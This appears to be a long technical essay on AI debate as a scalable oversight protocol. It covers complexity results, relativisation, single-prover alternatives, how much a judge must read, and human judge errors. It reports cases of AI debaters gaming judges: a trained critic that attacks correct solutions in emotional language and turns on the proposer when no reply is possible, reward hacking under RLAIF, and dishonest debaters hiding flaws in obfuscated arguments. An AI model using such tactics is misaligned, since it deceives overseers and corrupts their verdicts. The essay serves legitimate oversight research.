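### Provers who cannot talk to each other

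Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved a similar result for several provers. The provers may all be dishonest and agree on a plan in advance, but once the questioning starts, they can't communicate and each hears only its own questions. The judge can then check their answers against each other for contradictions. The class of problems with such proofs, MIP, equals NEXP. Their proof also uses polynomials over a finite field.

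If the provers share entangled qubits, quantum particles whose measurements are correlated, the class grows to RE. A problem is in RE if some program confirms every yes-answer in finite time, though it may run forever when the answer is no. The halting problem is outside R but in RE, because one can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called this result, MIP* = RE, one of the century's biggest surprises in the field.

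### Where the algebra fails for human judgement

At the end of sum-check, the judge evaluates the formula at x = 37 and y = 58. Suppose the formula contains a human judgement: x and y record whether a contract includes each of two optional clauses, and a lawyer decides whether the contract is fair. The lawyer can assess any of the four possible contracts, but x = 37 doesn't describe a contract, so there is nothing for the lawyer to assess.

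The judge could work out a value at that point by fitting a polynomial to the lawyer's answers about all four contracts. With 100 optional clauses, this would take 2¹⁰⁰ answers. A prover with unlimited computing power could still produce its summaries, but the judge couldn't carry out the final check.

The proof would work again if someone supplied the missing values. Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* studies a setting in which algorithms can consult both the oracle and a low-degree extension of it, a polynomial that matches the oracle's answers on zeros and ones and also has values elsewhere in the field. IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP both hold in this setting, but nobody has such an extension of a lawyer's answers.

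### No other single-prover method works for every oracle

Chang and colleagues showed that no cleverer proof can avoid the algebra for oracles in general. They considered a random oracle, whose answer to each possible question is fixed once by a coin toss. With probability 1, IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE relative to this oracle, and MIP is strictly smaller than NEXP.

The proof of the first result uses the claim that the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the n-bit questions. A computer with polynomial memory can check this by asking every question and tracking whether the number of yes answers so far is odd or even. For n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ questions, and the judge might have time for a million, so there must be a question that the judge almost never asks.

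Suppose the total is odd and an honest prover convinces the judge. Changing the oracle's answer to one question that the judge is very unlikely to ask makes the total even and the claim false, but a dishonest prover can still send the same messages. The judge can detect the change only by asking that question, so the judge almost always accepts the false claim. The method therefore fails for at least one oracle in each such pair. Chang and colleagues show that at every large enough n, any fixed method fails for at least a third of the oracles, so no method has any chance of being right at every length.

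A debate settles the same claim with one question to the oracle. Alice says whether the number of yes-answers is odd or even among the questions that start with 0, then does the same for those that start with 1. Bob picks a half she is wrong about, and they continue as they did with the primes. After 100 splits, one question is left, and the judge asks the oracle that question.

Replacing Bob's choice with a coin toss doesn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues show that the coin gives the judge some chance of catching a lie with any oracle, but that chance can be as small as it was for the primes. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) shows that debate against an opponent who speaks at random is exactly as powerful as IP with any oracle. With a random oracle, this kind of debate is therefore weaker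 than debate against an opponent who chooses well.

### Why the formula game works with any oracle

In the debate for TQBF, the judge evaluates the formula only after the debaters have set every variable to true or false. If the formula's value depends on a lawyer's answer about a contract, the debaters' choices specify one contract, and the judge asks the lawyer about it. Nobody needs to know how the lawyer reaches decisions, or what the lawyer would answer if a variable were set to 37 instead of true or false.

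The upper limit also holds, because the polynomial-memory search for the winner of a debate can pass the judge's questions to the oracle. So debate equals PSPACE for every oracle, as long as each question to the oracle fits in polynomial memory. Russell and Sundaram give only "By simulation" as their proof of this.

Irving concludes from these results that, as a rule of thumb, a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it holds with any shared oracle. His comparison of the requirements for each class shows what is lost by imposing this condition.

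| Class | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover, possibly dishonest | two competing debaters |
| NEXP | two provers who cannot communicate, possibly working together | two competing debaters and cross-examination |
| RE | two provers who share entangled qubits | two competing debaters and pointers to texts of any length |

In the middle column, every prover may be trying to deceive the judge. In the last column, the judge can ask a person, but needs opponents who really compete and play optimally, which is a much stronger assumption about the AI systems.

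Irving calls the rule only a heuristic and has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. He adds that someone may find an application that violates the rule, which could be good news because non-relativising techniques are often stronger. The rule also applies only when the judge is something like a person. If a formal verifier is available, as for a mathematical calculation, the algebraic techniques work. Researchers have already trained "self-proving" models that support their answers with interactive proofs of this kind.

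A protocol that relativises can still fail if real AI systems can't find the winning arguments. The oracle represents the limits of human judgement, but the debaters in these theorems have unlimited computing power.

A random oracle is also an extreme model of a person. Its answers to different questions are independent, whereas a lawyer who finds a contract fair will usually still find it fair after someone corrects a spelling mistake. The theorem of Chang and colleagues shows that no single-prover method works for *all* oracles, but it leaves open whether one works for the kinds of judgement people make.

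### Single-prover proofs that consult an oracle

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) take up that possibility in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them has to be truthful. They find the last condition particularly worrying because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in a given case.

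How strong this objection is depends on the form of the debate. In the formal game, one debater is always assigned the true side and does not need to be honest by disposition. The theorem does require that debater to play well, and a weaker model assigned the true side could lose. When debaters choose their own answers, both might also choose the same false one, so more depends on whether training rewards honesty.

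Single-prover methods face a limit that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. For computations of t steps that consult a random oracle, no single-prover method can work in general unless the number of questions the judge asks grows in proportion to t. The judge therefore saves little compared with running the computation without the prover. This remains true if the prover and judge exchange many messages, and even if the judge only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

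*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes such a case from drug discovery. An AI system claims that a molecule passes all of a long series of laboratory tests. If the results are independent, any test the judge skips might be the one that fails. Suppose there are 1,000 tests and the molecule fails one. A judge who repeats 100 of them at random misses the failure 90% of the time. In a debate, Bob would name the failed test and the judge would repeat only that one.

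Chen and colleagues avoid the barrier by restricting the problem, mainly to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, if 70% of 10,000 reviewers vote for a proposal, changing 1% of the votes can't alter the majority.

Robustness makes spot checks effective. In the simplest protocol, the prover first runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so that it can't change the record later. It then uses an established cryptographic method to prove that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. This proof doesn't involve the oracle, because the answers are already in the record. Finally, the judge picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle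 those questions.

If the claimed result is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. For ε = 1%, a judge who asks 200 questions has at most a 13.5% chance of missing every wrong answer. With 1,000 questions, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. The number of questions depends only on ε, so it is the same whether the full computation needs ten thousand answers or ten million.

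Chen and colleagues prove four theorems of this general kind. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions in the full computation, and D is the computation's depth, the length of its longest chain of steps. The entries omit constant and logarithmic factors, as well as factors that depend on question length or the required level of certainty.

| Setting | Questions the judge asks | Judge's running time | Rounds | Protects against |
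|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D | any prover |
| robust, questions in d successive levels | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | any prover |
| robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | a fixed number | polynomial-time provers |
| low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | n | log n | polynomial-time provers |

The first two protocols mainly save human effort. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 1%, the judge asks the oracle only hundreds of questions, but the term εℓD is still a million. The second protocol is harder to build because a later question may depend on earlier answers, so the judge has to check that the prover recorded both the right question and the right answer. To make this check possible, the prover sends a checksum of each level's record at the start, which limits how much the prover can change the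 record later.

The fourth theorem requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial instead of requiring robustness. The oracle then has values throughout the field, which the proof of IP = PSPACE relies on. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding its questions and another encoding the answers. The judge picks a random point, learns the encoded question and answer there, and asks the oracle that single question. If the committed answers don't match the oracle's, the encoded answer and the oracle's reply will almost certainly differ at a random point.

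Any database can be converted into such an oracle by extending its entries to a polynomial. But each new value may depend on the whole database, so someone has to compute the values and the judge has to trust them. It is not obvious how to convert human judgement in this way.

### How much the restrictions exclude

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on every answer being right is of little use. They also suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

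Yet one of Chen and colleagues' motivating examples is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose it has 1,000 passages and the judge asks 11 people about each. Six wrong answers about the same passage are enough to hide a mistake, so the overall verdict can tolerate only five wrong answers out of 11,000. Spot checks would then take about 4,400 questions, more than the 1,000 needed to ask one person about each passage. Asking more people protects against individual slips but doesn't make the overall verdict robust. Chen and colleagues list as open problems how to formalise the use of redundancy and which realistic tasks are robust.

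These theorems also don't replace the ones about debate and PSPACE. They apply to computations that the prover can carry out in polynomial time, and the robustness requirement excludes problems like the one about odd and even totals, where changing a single answer changes the result. For PSPACE problems with an arbitrary oracle, the judge still needs a second debater to challenge the first.

Later work has made single-prover protocols more efficient for robust computations. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which the judge can return the prover to an earlier state, much as cross-examination questions an earlier copy of a debater. The prover computes a long encoded record but doesn't send it. The judge asks for one entry, restores the prover to the moment when it finished the record, and asks for another. The prover can't adapt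 its answers to earlier questions because it no longer remembers them. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint and works against provers with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a digit-recognising network modelled on the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The largest computation consulted this network about 67 million times. The judge consulted it a median of about 76 times, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. After a one-time preparation, the judge took an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly. For computations with fewer than about seven million consultations, running them directly was faster. The computations were built to be robust, so the experiment shows that the protocol can run efficiently, but not how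 often real tasks are robust enough for it.

Chiesa and colleagues offer a third way round the barrier, which requires neither an opponent nor robustness. Whoever answers a question signs the question and answer with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The prover then shows that it has correctly signed answers for the whole computation, so the judge doesn't have to ask any of the questions again. This would work for the molecule if the laboratory signs its results and the judge trusts the laboratory. Signatures reduce the work of checking answers, but someone must still answer every question. An AI system that has learned to predict people's answers could not use its predictions in place of signed ones.

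All these single-prover protocols require the judge to have a description of the computation, even if the judge could never carry it out. For the contract, this might be a list of the passages and what to ask about each. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a similar protocol could work without such a description. It would have to when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

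## How much the judge must read, and what a judge's errors do

In most of the debates described so far, the judge reads everything the debaters say. A transcript of polynomial length can still be too long for a person to read, and human time is one of the most expensive parts of supervision. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be certain of the right verdict, provided the debater on the right side plays well.

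Every bit the judge reads counts, whether it comes from the question or the transcript. The debaters know the whole question and can write as much as they like. The judge can choose each bit to read after seeing the previous ones.

### Checking one gate out of a million

We can write any computation on inputs of a fixed length as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two true-or-false values into one. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, outputs "true". In a single-step challenge, she writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, the value Alice gave for it and the values of its inputs. The number takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits.

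A circuit with three gates can test whether x and y differ. Gate 1 computes "x or y", gate 2 computes "not both x and y", and gate 3 outputs "true" if gates 1 and 2 are both true. When x and y are both true, the correct output is "false". Alice claims the output is "true", so she writes "true" for all three gates. Bob names gate 2 as the wrong one. The judge sees that x and y are both true, so Alice's value for gate 2 is wrong.

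Bob can always find such a gate when Alice's claim is false. If she writes "false" for the final gate, she contradicts her claim, and Bob only has to point to that value. Otherwise at least one of her values is wrong. The first wrong value, in the order of the computation, belongs to a gate whose inputs are right, so it can't follow from them. If Alice's claim is true, she writes the correct values, and any gate Bob names will pass the check.

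The judge can read so little because Alice writes a transcript as long as the computation. In the halving debates about primes, the transcript stays short even when the computation is exponentially long. The proof also assumes that the judge already knows the circuit, so the 23 bits don't include looking up where the inputs of the named gate come from. A person would have to look this up, and the two 20-bit gate numbers would add 40 bits.

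### How few bits could be enough

Another method works well when the circuit's depth, the largest number of gates between an input and the output, is small. The debaters start at the output and work backwards. If Alice says that an "or" gate is true, she points to an input that she says is true. If she says that an "and" gate is true, both inputs must be true, so Bob points to one that he says is false. After at most d moves in a circuit of depth d, they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads the pointers and that bit, which is at most d + 1 bits in total.

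Suppose the question is whether 2²⁰ switches are all on. A tree of "and" gates with depth 20 can decide this, so the judge reads 21 bits. No debate can decide it if the judge reads only 20. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place, the second is in one of two places, depending on the first, and the third is in one of four. Across all possible debates, 20 reads can reach at most 2²⁰ − 1 different places, one fewer than the number of switches, so there is a switch the judge never reads. Flipping it could change the correct answer but not which debater can force a win.

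The same argument shows that the judge needs more than log n bits for any problem in which each of the n bits of the question can affect the answer. For some circuits, the bound from depth is far above this minimum. If a circuit has a million gates and a depth of 1,000, walking back through it takes up to 1,001 bits, while a single-step challenge still takes 23 bits.

### Letting the debaters do the judge's computation

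A single-step challenge can also replace running the judge's algorithm H. When the debate ends, Alice writes down the value of every gate in H's circuit, and Bob names one gate for the judge to check. If the circuit has 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, the judge reads 33 bits.

Because H runs in polynomial time, its circuit has at most about nᶜ gates for some constant c, and the judge reads about c × log n + 3 bits. The judge therefore needs to read only O(log n) bits for any problem that debate can decide. Repeating the construction on the new, simpler judge doesn't reduce this number further.

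Under the full theorem, a judge can decide a problem by reading O(log n) bits exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the algorithm also receives advice, a text of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The advice need not be computable. If the right answer is the same for all inputs of a given length, one bit of advice supplies it, even if no program could compute that bit from the length. The theorem involves advice because debate query complexity treats each length separately, so the judge for 1,000-bit questions can be unrelated to the judge for 1,001-bit questions.

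To prove the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most a × log n bits. By the counting argument for the switches, there are fewer than nᵃ places the judge could ever look. The debaters can skip every round that the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. If the honest debater's next move depends on a skipped round, it can imagine some reply by the opponent and continue from there. The advice is a table of polynomial size that lists which bit the judge reads next after each series of answers. An algorithm with polynomial memory can then search the debate for the winner, as before.

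*Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. This is close to the lower bound, but the upper bound depends on the exponent c. If H needs n² gates, the judge reads about 43 bits, and if it needs n³, about 63, which is still only about eight characters of ordinary text.

### Judges who toss coins

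Tossing coins barely reduces how much the judge must read. If all n bits of the question can matter, a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time still has to read at least log n − 3 bits. The proof pairs up questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. For each pair, it constructs a transcript in which Alice argues as she honestly would if the answer were yes, and Bob as he honestly would if it were no. This transcript could arise from honest play on either question. A judge who doesn't read the differing bit gives the same verdict on both questions, so one verdict is wrong. A judge who reads fewer than log n − 3 bits misses the differing bit in at least 7/8 of the pairs, and is therefore wrong at least 7/16 of the time.

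Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that if two debaters use the right format, a judge who tosses coins and reads a constant number of bits of their debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, with a limited chance of error. This older theorem is consistent with the previous result because only bits of the debate count towards that number, not bits of the question.

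The right format is an error-correcting code, which makes random checks effective, as a similar encoding did for Alice's table in the games between players who forget. *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes how coding makes a debate "stable", so that when Alice is wrong, Bob can make the transcript differ in a constant fraction of its places from any transcript that would let her win. Alice then adds a proof about the judge's computation, which can also be checked at random. People couldn't argue in such a code, and Alice's proof requires the judge's algorithm to be written out explicitly.

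### Why it is hard to prove that a judge must read more

If a circuit with s gates solves a problem, the judge needs to read at most log s + 3 bits. A proof that the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits for some problem in NP, where n is the length of the question in bits, would therefore show that every circuit for that problem needs at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that *Debate is efficient with your time* cites for a problem in NP is about 5n gates. Progress on such bounds has been very slow, so proving that the judge must read 26 bits for a question of 2²⁰ bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

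The single-step challenge has a more practical limitation when the judge is a person, because nobody can write a person's judgement out as a circuit. If a computation consults a person at some of its steps and Bob challenges one of them, the person has to read that step's whole question and answer it correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how much the judge must read when the judge is opaque or has to answer questions about human values.

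### One wrong answer in a million cases

In the theorem about debate and PSPACE, we can choose the judge's algorithm for each problem, and the judge follows it without error. With a human judge, we can choose the instructions but not the person's habits and false beliefs.

Even very rare mistakes can matter. Suppose Alice correctly claims that a million cases all pass some test, and Bob can name one case for the judge to examine. If the judge is right about 99.999% of the cases, the judge would wrongly fail ten. Bob names one of the ten and wins every time, although he is wrong. If he chose a case at random, he would win once in 100,000 debates. Similarly, if Alice falsely claims that there is a case that passes, she can win by naming one that the judge would wrongly pass.

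To be safe against Bob, the judge would need an error rate well below one in a million. If the judge erred independently on each case at a rate of exactly one in a million, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one error in a million cases.

In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters found such weak points. When the judge saw six random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the ten digits. In the debates, successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar pattern when AI systems do alignment research under human review. Optimisation removes the mistakes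 that reviewers catch, leaving those they are least likely to notice.

### Errors that repetition removes, and errors that it doesn't

Bob can exploit the ten cases only because the judge would always get them wrong. If the judge instead errs at random, with the same small probability on every case, Bob gains nothing by choosing one case over another. If that probability is 10%, he has a 10% chance of an undeserved win, however many cases he can choose from.

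Repetition can make this chance much smaller. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority of them is wrong less than 1% of the time. But error rates usually vary between questions, and Bob will choose the ones people find hardest. If each person has a 45% chance of error, reducing the majority's error rate to 1% takes more than 500 people. If the chance is 55%, a majority of that many people is wrong about 99% of the time.

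When an error is systematic, meaning that most people would make it, asking more people makes it more certain. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that human biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. A panel of AI judges may do no better, because AI systems that share weights or training data can also share mistakes.

Irving and colleagues were particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than whether it follows from the premises. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They argued that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited in practice only by the strength of the debaters, but they didn't know whether people are above that threshold.

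They suggest looking for people who judge well, giving their votes more weight, and training the others. Psychologists have had some success using tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness to predict who is prone to belief bias. The evidence on working conditions is less clear, since one study that Irving and colleagues cite found that time pressure affects belief bias and another did not. Confirmation bias, a related problem, is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, describe it as a challenge for scalable oversight because it can cause evaluators to make systematic errors.

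### Judges who see three statements at a time

A debate may also be too long for the judge to follow as a whole. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this judge is as powerful as one who understands everything, and debate still decides all of PSPACE. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game of Go between professionals by checking that each move follows the rules and counting the final score, without understanding why the players chose their moves.

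In the prime-counting debate, too, the judge only has to compare each split with the claim it divides. This works because each claim contains everything the later ones depend on. But in an argument about economic policy, statement 60 might depend on a qualification in statement 5. A judge who sees three statements at a time would miss a contradiction between those two unless the debaters kept repeating the qualification.

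Even a small chance of error per judgment can make a mistake likely over a long debate. A debate of 100 statements has 98 windows of three consecutive statements. If the judge has an independent 1-in-200 chance of misjudging each window, the chance of at least one mistake is 39%. The debaters could reduce this risk with a single-step challenge, in which one of them names the window that breaks the rules and the judge examines only that one. Irving and colleagues also worried that judging through windows would feel unnatural to people and make them more prone to error.

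### Checking a step without knowing what the words mean

Another of their examples is a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they reach a step simple enough for the judge to check, though it may still contain unfamiliar words.

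In the example, both debaters accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Bob concludes that the free functor is unique, and Alice disputes this. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows, because the inference doesn't depend on what the terms mean.

The judge can check the form of the step but has to rely on the debaters for the premises. Two of the premises in this example are loose. Mathematicians use many different forgetful functors, and left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, so any two have the same structure but need not be identical. A mathematician would supply the missing conditions without thinking, but a judge who doesn't know the field can't tell whether a missing condition is harmless, so the opposing debater has to judge that.

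Belief bias also weakens a judge's ability to check form alone. The judge may reject a valid step because its conclusion is unbelievable, or accept a faulty one because its conclusion is familiar. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and pointed out that people often reason with complex concepts in ways nobody knows how to formalise. Barnes and colleagues chose physics puzzles for their debates partly because these require concepts that the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing. They were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and wanted to test it on less exact reasoning.

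### Telling the judge that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest because this makes judging easier. A judge can then accept any claim both debaters agree on and rule against anyone caught in a lie. Detecting one lie is often much easier than weighing two whole arguments.

Even if the assumption is false, optimal play may be unaffected. Suppose that under this instruction an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. A dishonest debater would then do better by becoming honest, so optimal play is honest. Debates between two liars may end in absurd verdicts, but they don't occur under optimal play. They may well occur early in training, and Barnes and colleagues worried that the judge would then fail to reward the less dishonest side. A reader replied that the judge would usually catch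 the more blatant liar first, which would push training toward honesty.

Cryptographers rely on a similar assumption when a weak computer hands work to stronger ones. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives methods that let a client who sends the same computation to two or more servers get the right answer if at least one server is honest. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype for Windows programs, tested on commercial cloud servers, that was efficient enough for practical use. The referee in these systems, however, is a computer that checks a step of a program without error.

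A human judge might also wrongly conclude that an honest debater has lied. If the judge firmly believes something false, the honest debater has to contradict it at some point, and the judge may take this as proof of dishonesty. Under the instruction, that one mistake decides the debate.

### Letting Bob overrule some of the judge's answers

In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to protect debates from systematic human errors. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses at most a fraction ε of the questions. Whenever a person answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

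If Alice's claim is false, Bob can correct every answer that people get wrong and leave the rest unchanged. All the answers in the debate are then correct, and Alice loses as she would before a perfect judge. If her claim is true, she wins only if she has an argument that works whichever answers Bob replaces. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the protocol therefore never accepts a false claim, but it rejects true claims that have no such argument.

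In the example with a million cases, suppose ε is one in 100,000 and each case counts equally, so Bob can replace ten answers. He needs to replace only one to defeat the claim that every case passes, so Alice can't establish this claim by having people examine cases, even if it is true. As with robust computations, she can still establish a claim that ten answers can't overturn. For example, if 70% of the cases pass, she can establish that at least 60% do.

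Wei Dai raised a more general version of this problem in a comment. Suppose the judge is an oracle for the halting problem, the question is whether a particular program T ever stops, and ε is a fraction of all programs. Only a tiny share of programs are relevant to T, so Bob can replace the oracle's answers for all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

Dai also asked how to measure ε when there are no known right answers to compare with people's. One reply was to give some of the questions to teams of experts with much more time and see how often their answers differ. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but people may get a larger share of questions wrong than that.

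People might be right about 99.9% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer every debate towards the remaining 0.1%. Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters ask, so they could measure errors on those instead. They would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about these questions, which may be very strange.

Bob's set is also far too large to write down. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, asks him about each question as it comes up, and resets him every time. It also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't claim too many. But Cliff has to know before the debate begins which of all possible questions he will need. Irving considered building up Cliff's choices gradually during the debate, but questions in different branches of an argument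 can overlap, and he didn't know how to divide Cliff's allowance among the branches.

### A critic who learned what the judge would believe

*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, published in July 2026, reports what happened when debaters were trained against a judge that makes mistakes. The debates were about hard competition mathematics questions with known answers, which the judge didn't see. One copy of a language model, Qwen3-30B, proposed a solution, and another copy criticised it. The judge, a weaker model called Llama 3.1 8B, then decided whether the solution was acceptable. In the longer version, the proposer could reply to the criticism, and the critic had the last word.

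Training changed the debaters but not the judge. Each step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer whose solutions the judge assessed without hearing a critic, and another that was rewarded directly for correct answers.

The accuracy of the proposed solutions rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both forms of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers, as the researchers had expected. When they used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods gave similar results. This judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

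But in the longer debates, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, the critic would even agree at first that the solution seemed correct, then denounce it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

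This error is systematic in the sense used above, because the judge consistently gave way to a certain kind of language and training selected for that language. The researchers mainly blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong and gave it the last word. They suggested penalising the critic for objections that the proposer can expose as baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether such changes would produce a sound set of rules or only make the failures harder to see.

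The solutions could improve while the verdicts got worse because training depends on comparisons between solutions. For example, a judge who rejects 95% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones still accepts correct solutions at four times the rate of wrong ones. Someone who only wants the solutions might tolerate this. In the theorems, however, the verdict is the answer to the question, so a judge who rejects most correct solutions has failed.

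The results come from a single random seed and one set of questions. The researchers also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic, so they make no claim about which method is better. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported clearer evidence that a critic helps, also on mathematics. When a single model trained on a judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. Training through debate reduced this problem.

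Studies disagree about whether longer debates protect a weak judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that rebuttals added nothing to the critic's opening statement on problems in code, logic and mathematics. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that more rounds of debate reduced the damage once selecting for answers the judge likes began to exploit the judge's errors. The judge faced different kinds of pressure in the two studies, because the critic in the first was free to agree with the solution and had no fixed reason to mislead. The second study also found no measurable difference between a critic that improved alongside the proposer and one that stayed the same.

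## What happens when the honest debater has limited computing power

The proofs for PSPACE and NEXP limit the judge's computing power but not the debaters'. Alice may have to explore around 2¹⁰⁰ settings to set the first variable of a quantified formula with 100 variables. Bob may have to run a whole simulation to find its false half, and no real system could run one with 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought there had been too much optimism about what a debater with limited computing power could do. Nobody expected AI systems to have unlimited computing power, but, as *Debate update* explains, the hope was that a trained system would have clever internal ways of representing huge problems. It could then show the judge the few parts of an argument that mattered, without working through the rest in terms a person understands.

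### Guessing which half is false

Suppose Alice's claim rests on 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and exactly one of them is wrong. In a halving debate, Bob repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining steps to examine, and after 20 choices a single step is left. If he can't tell which half contains the error, he has to guess each time, and he reaches the error in about one in a million debates. In the rest, the judge checks a correct step and rules for Alice.

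Extra errors help Bob less than one might expect, because each guess discards about half of those that remain. With a thousand errors scattered over the million steps, about one is left after ten guesses, and Bob still has ten guesses to make. Barnes and colleagues give the general rule that Bob will probably miss every error if the number of rounds is much larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors. They call this the long computation problem.

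An honest debater, Bob, can be certain that his opponent, Alice, is wrong and still have to guess which of her claims is false. In one example, they debate whether any string of bits has a certain property. Bob has an indirect argument that such a string exists, but he doesn't know what it is. Alice says there is none, splits all the strings into two groups, and claims that neither group contains one. Bob has no reason to challenge her claim about one group rather than the other.

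An honest debater with limited computing power can lose even when he knows he is right. Suppose Alice claims that no two 300-bit texts share a 256-bit cryptographic fingerprint. Bob knows she is wrong, because there are more texts than fingerprints. But cryptographers design fingerprints so that nobody can find a matching pair, so Bob can't steer the debate towards one. The debate will almost certainly end with two texts whose fingerprints differ, and Alice will win.

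Barnes met the same problem while playing both sides of a physics debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction both jets must reach the same distance, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet would reach farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but the team wanted each verdict to depend on one small claim, because it doubted that judges could weigh two whole arguments in a field they don't understand.

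Approximate knowledge can even help Alice hide an error. In another example from Barnes and colleagues, both debaters can count exactly how many numbers in a short range have some property, but can only estimate the count for longer ranges. Suppose a short range has up to 1,000 numbers, and both debaters happen to know the exact total for one range of 1,024,000. Alice claims a total that is ten too high. She estimates the count for each half, then adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to her total. Each half is about five too high, and after the next split each quarter is about two and a half too high.

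After ten splits, the excess has fallen to an average of about a hundredth per range. Counts are whole numbers, so if the estimates are good, Alice can overstate the count by one in about one range out of a hundred and give the exact count in the others. Bob can now count a range himself, but he usually finds no error.

### How Alice can hide a flaw from herself

*Debate update* reports that, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build what they call an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but the argument is too long to search and neither knows where the error is.

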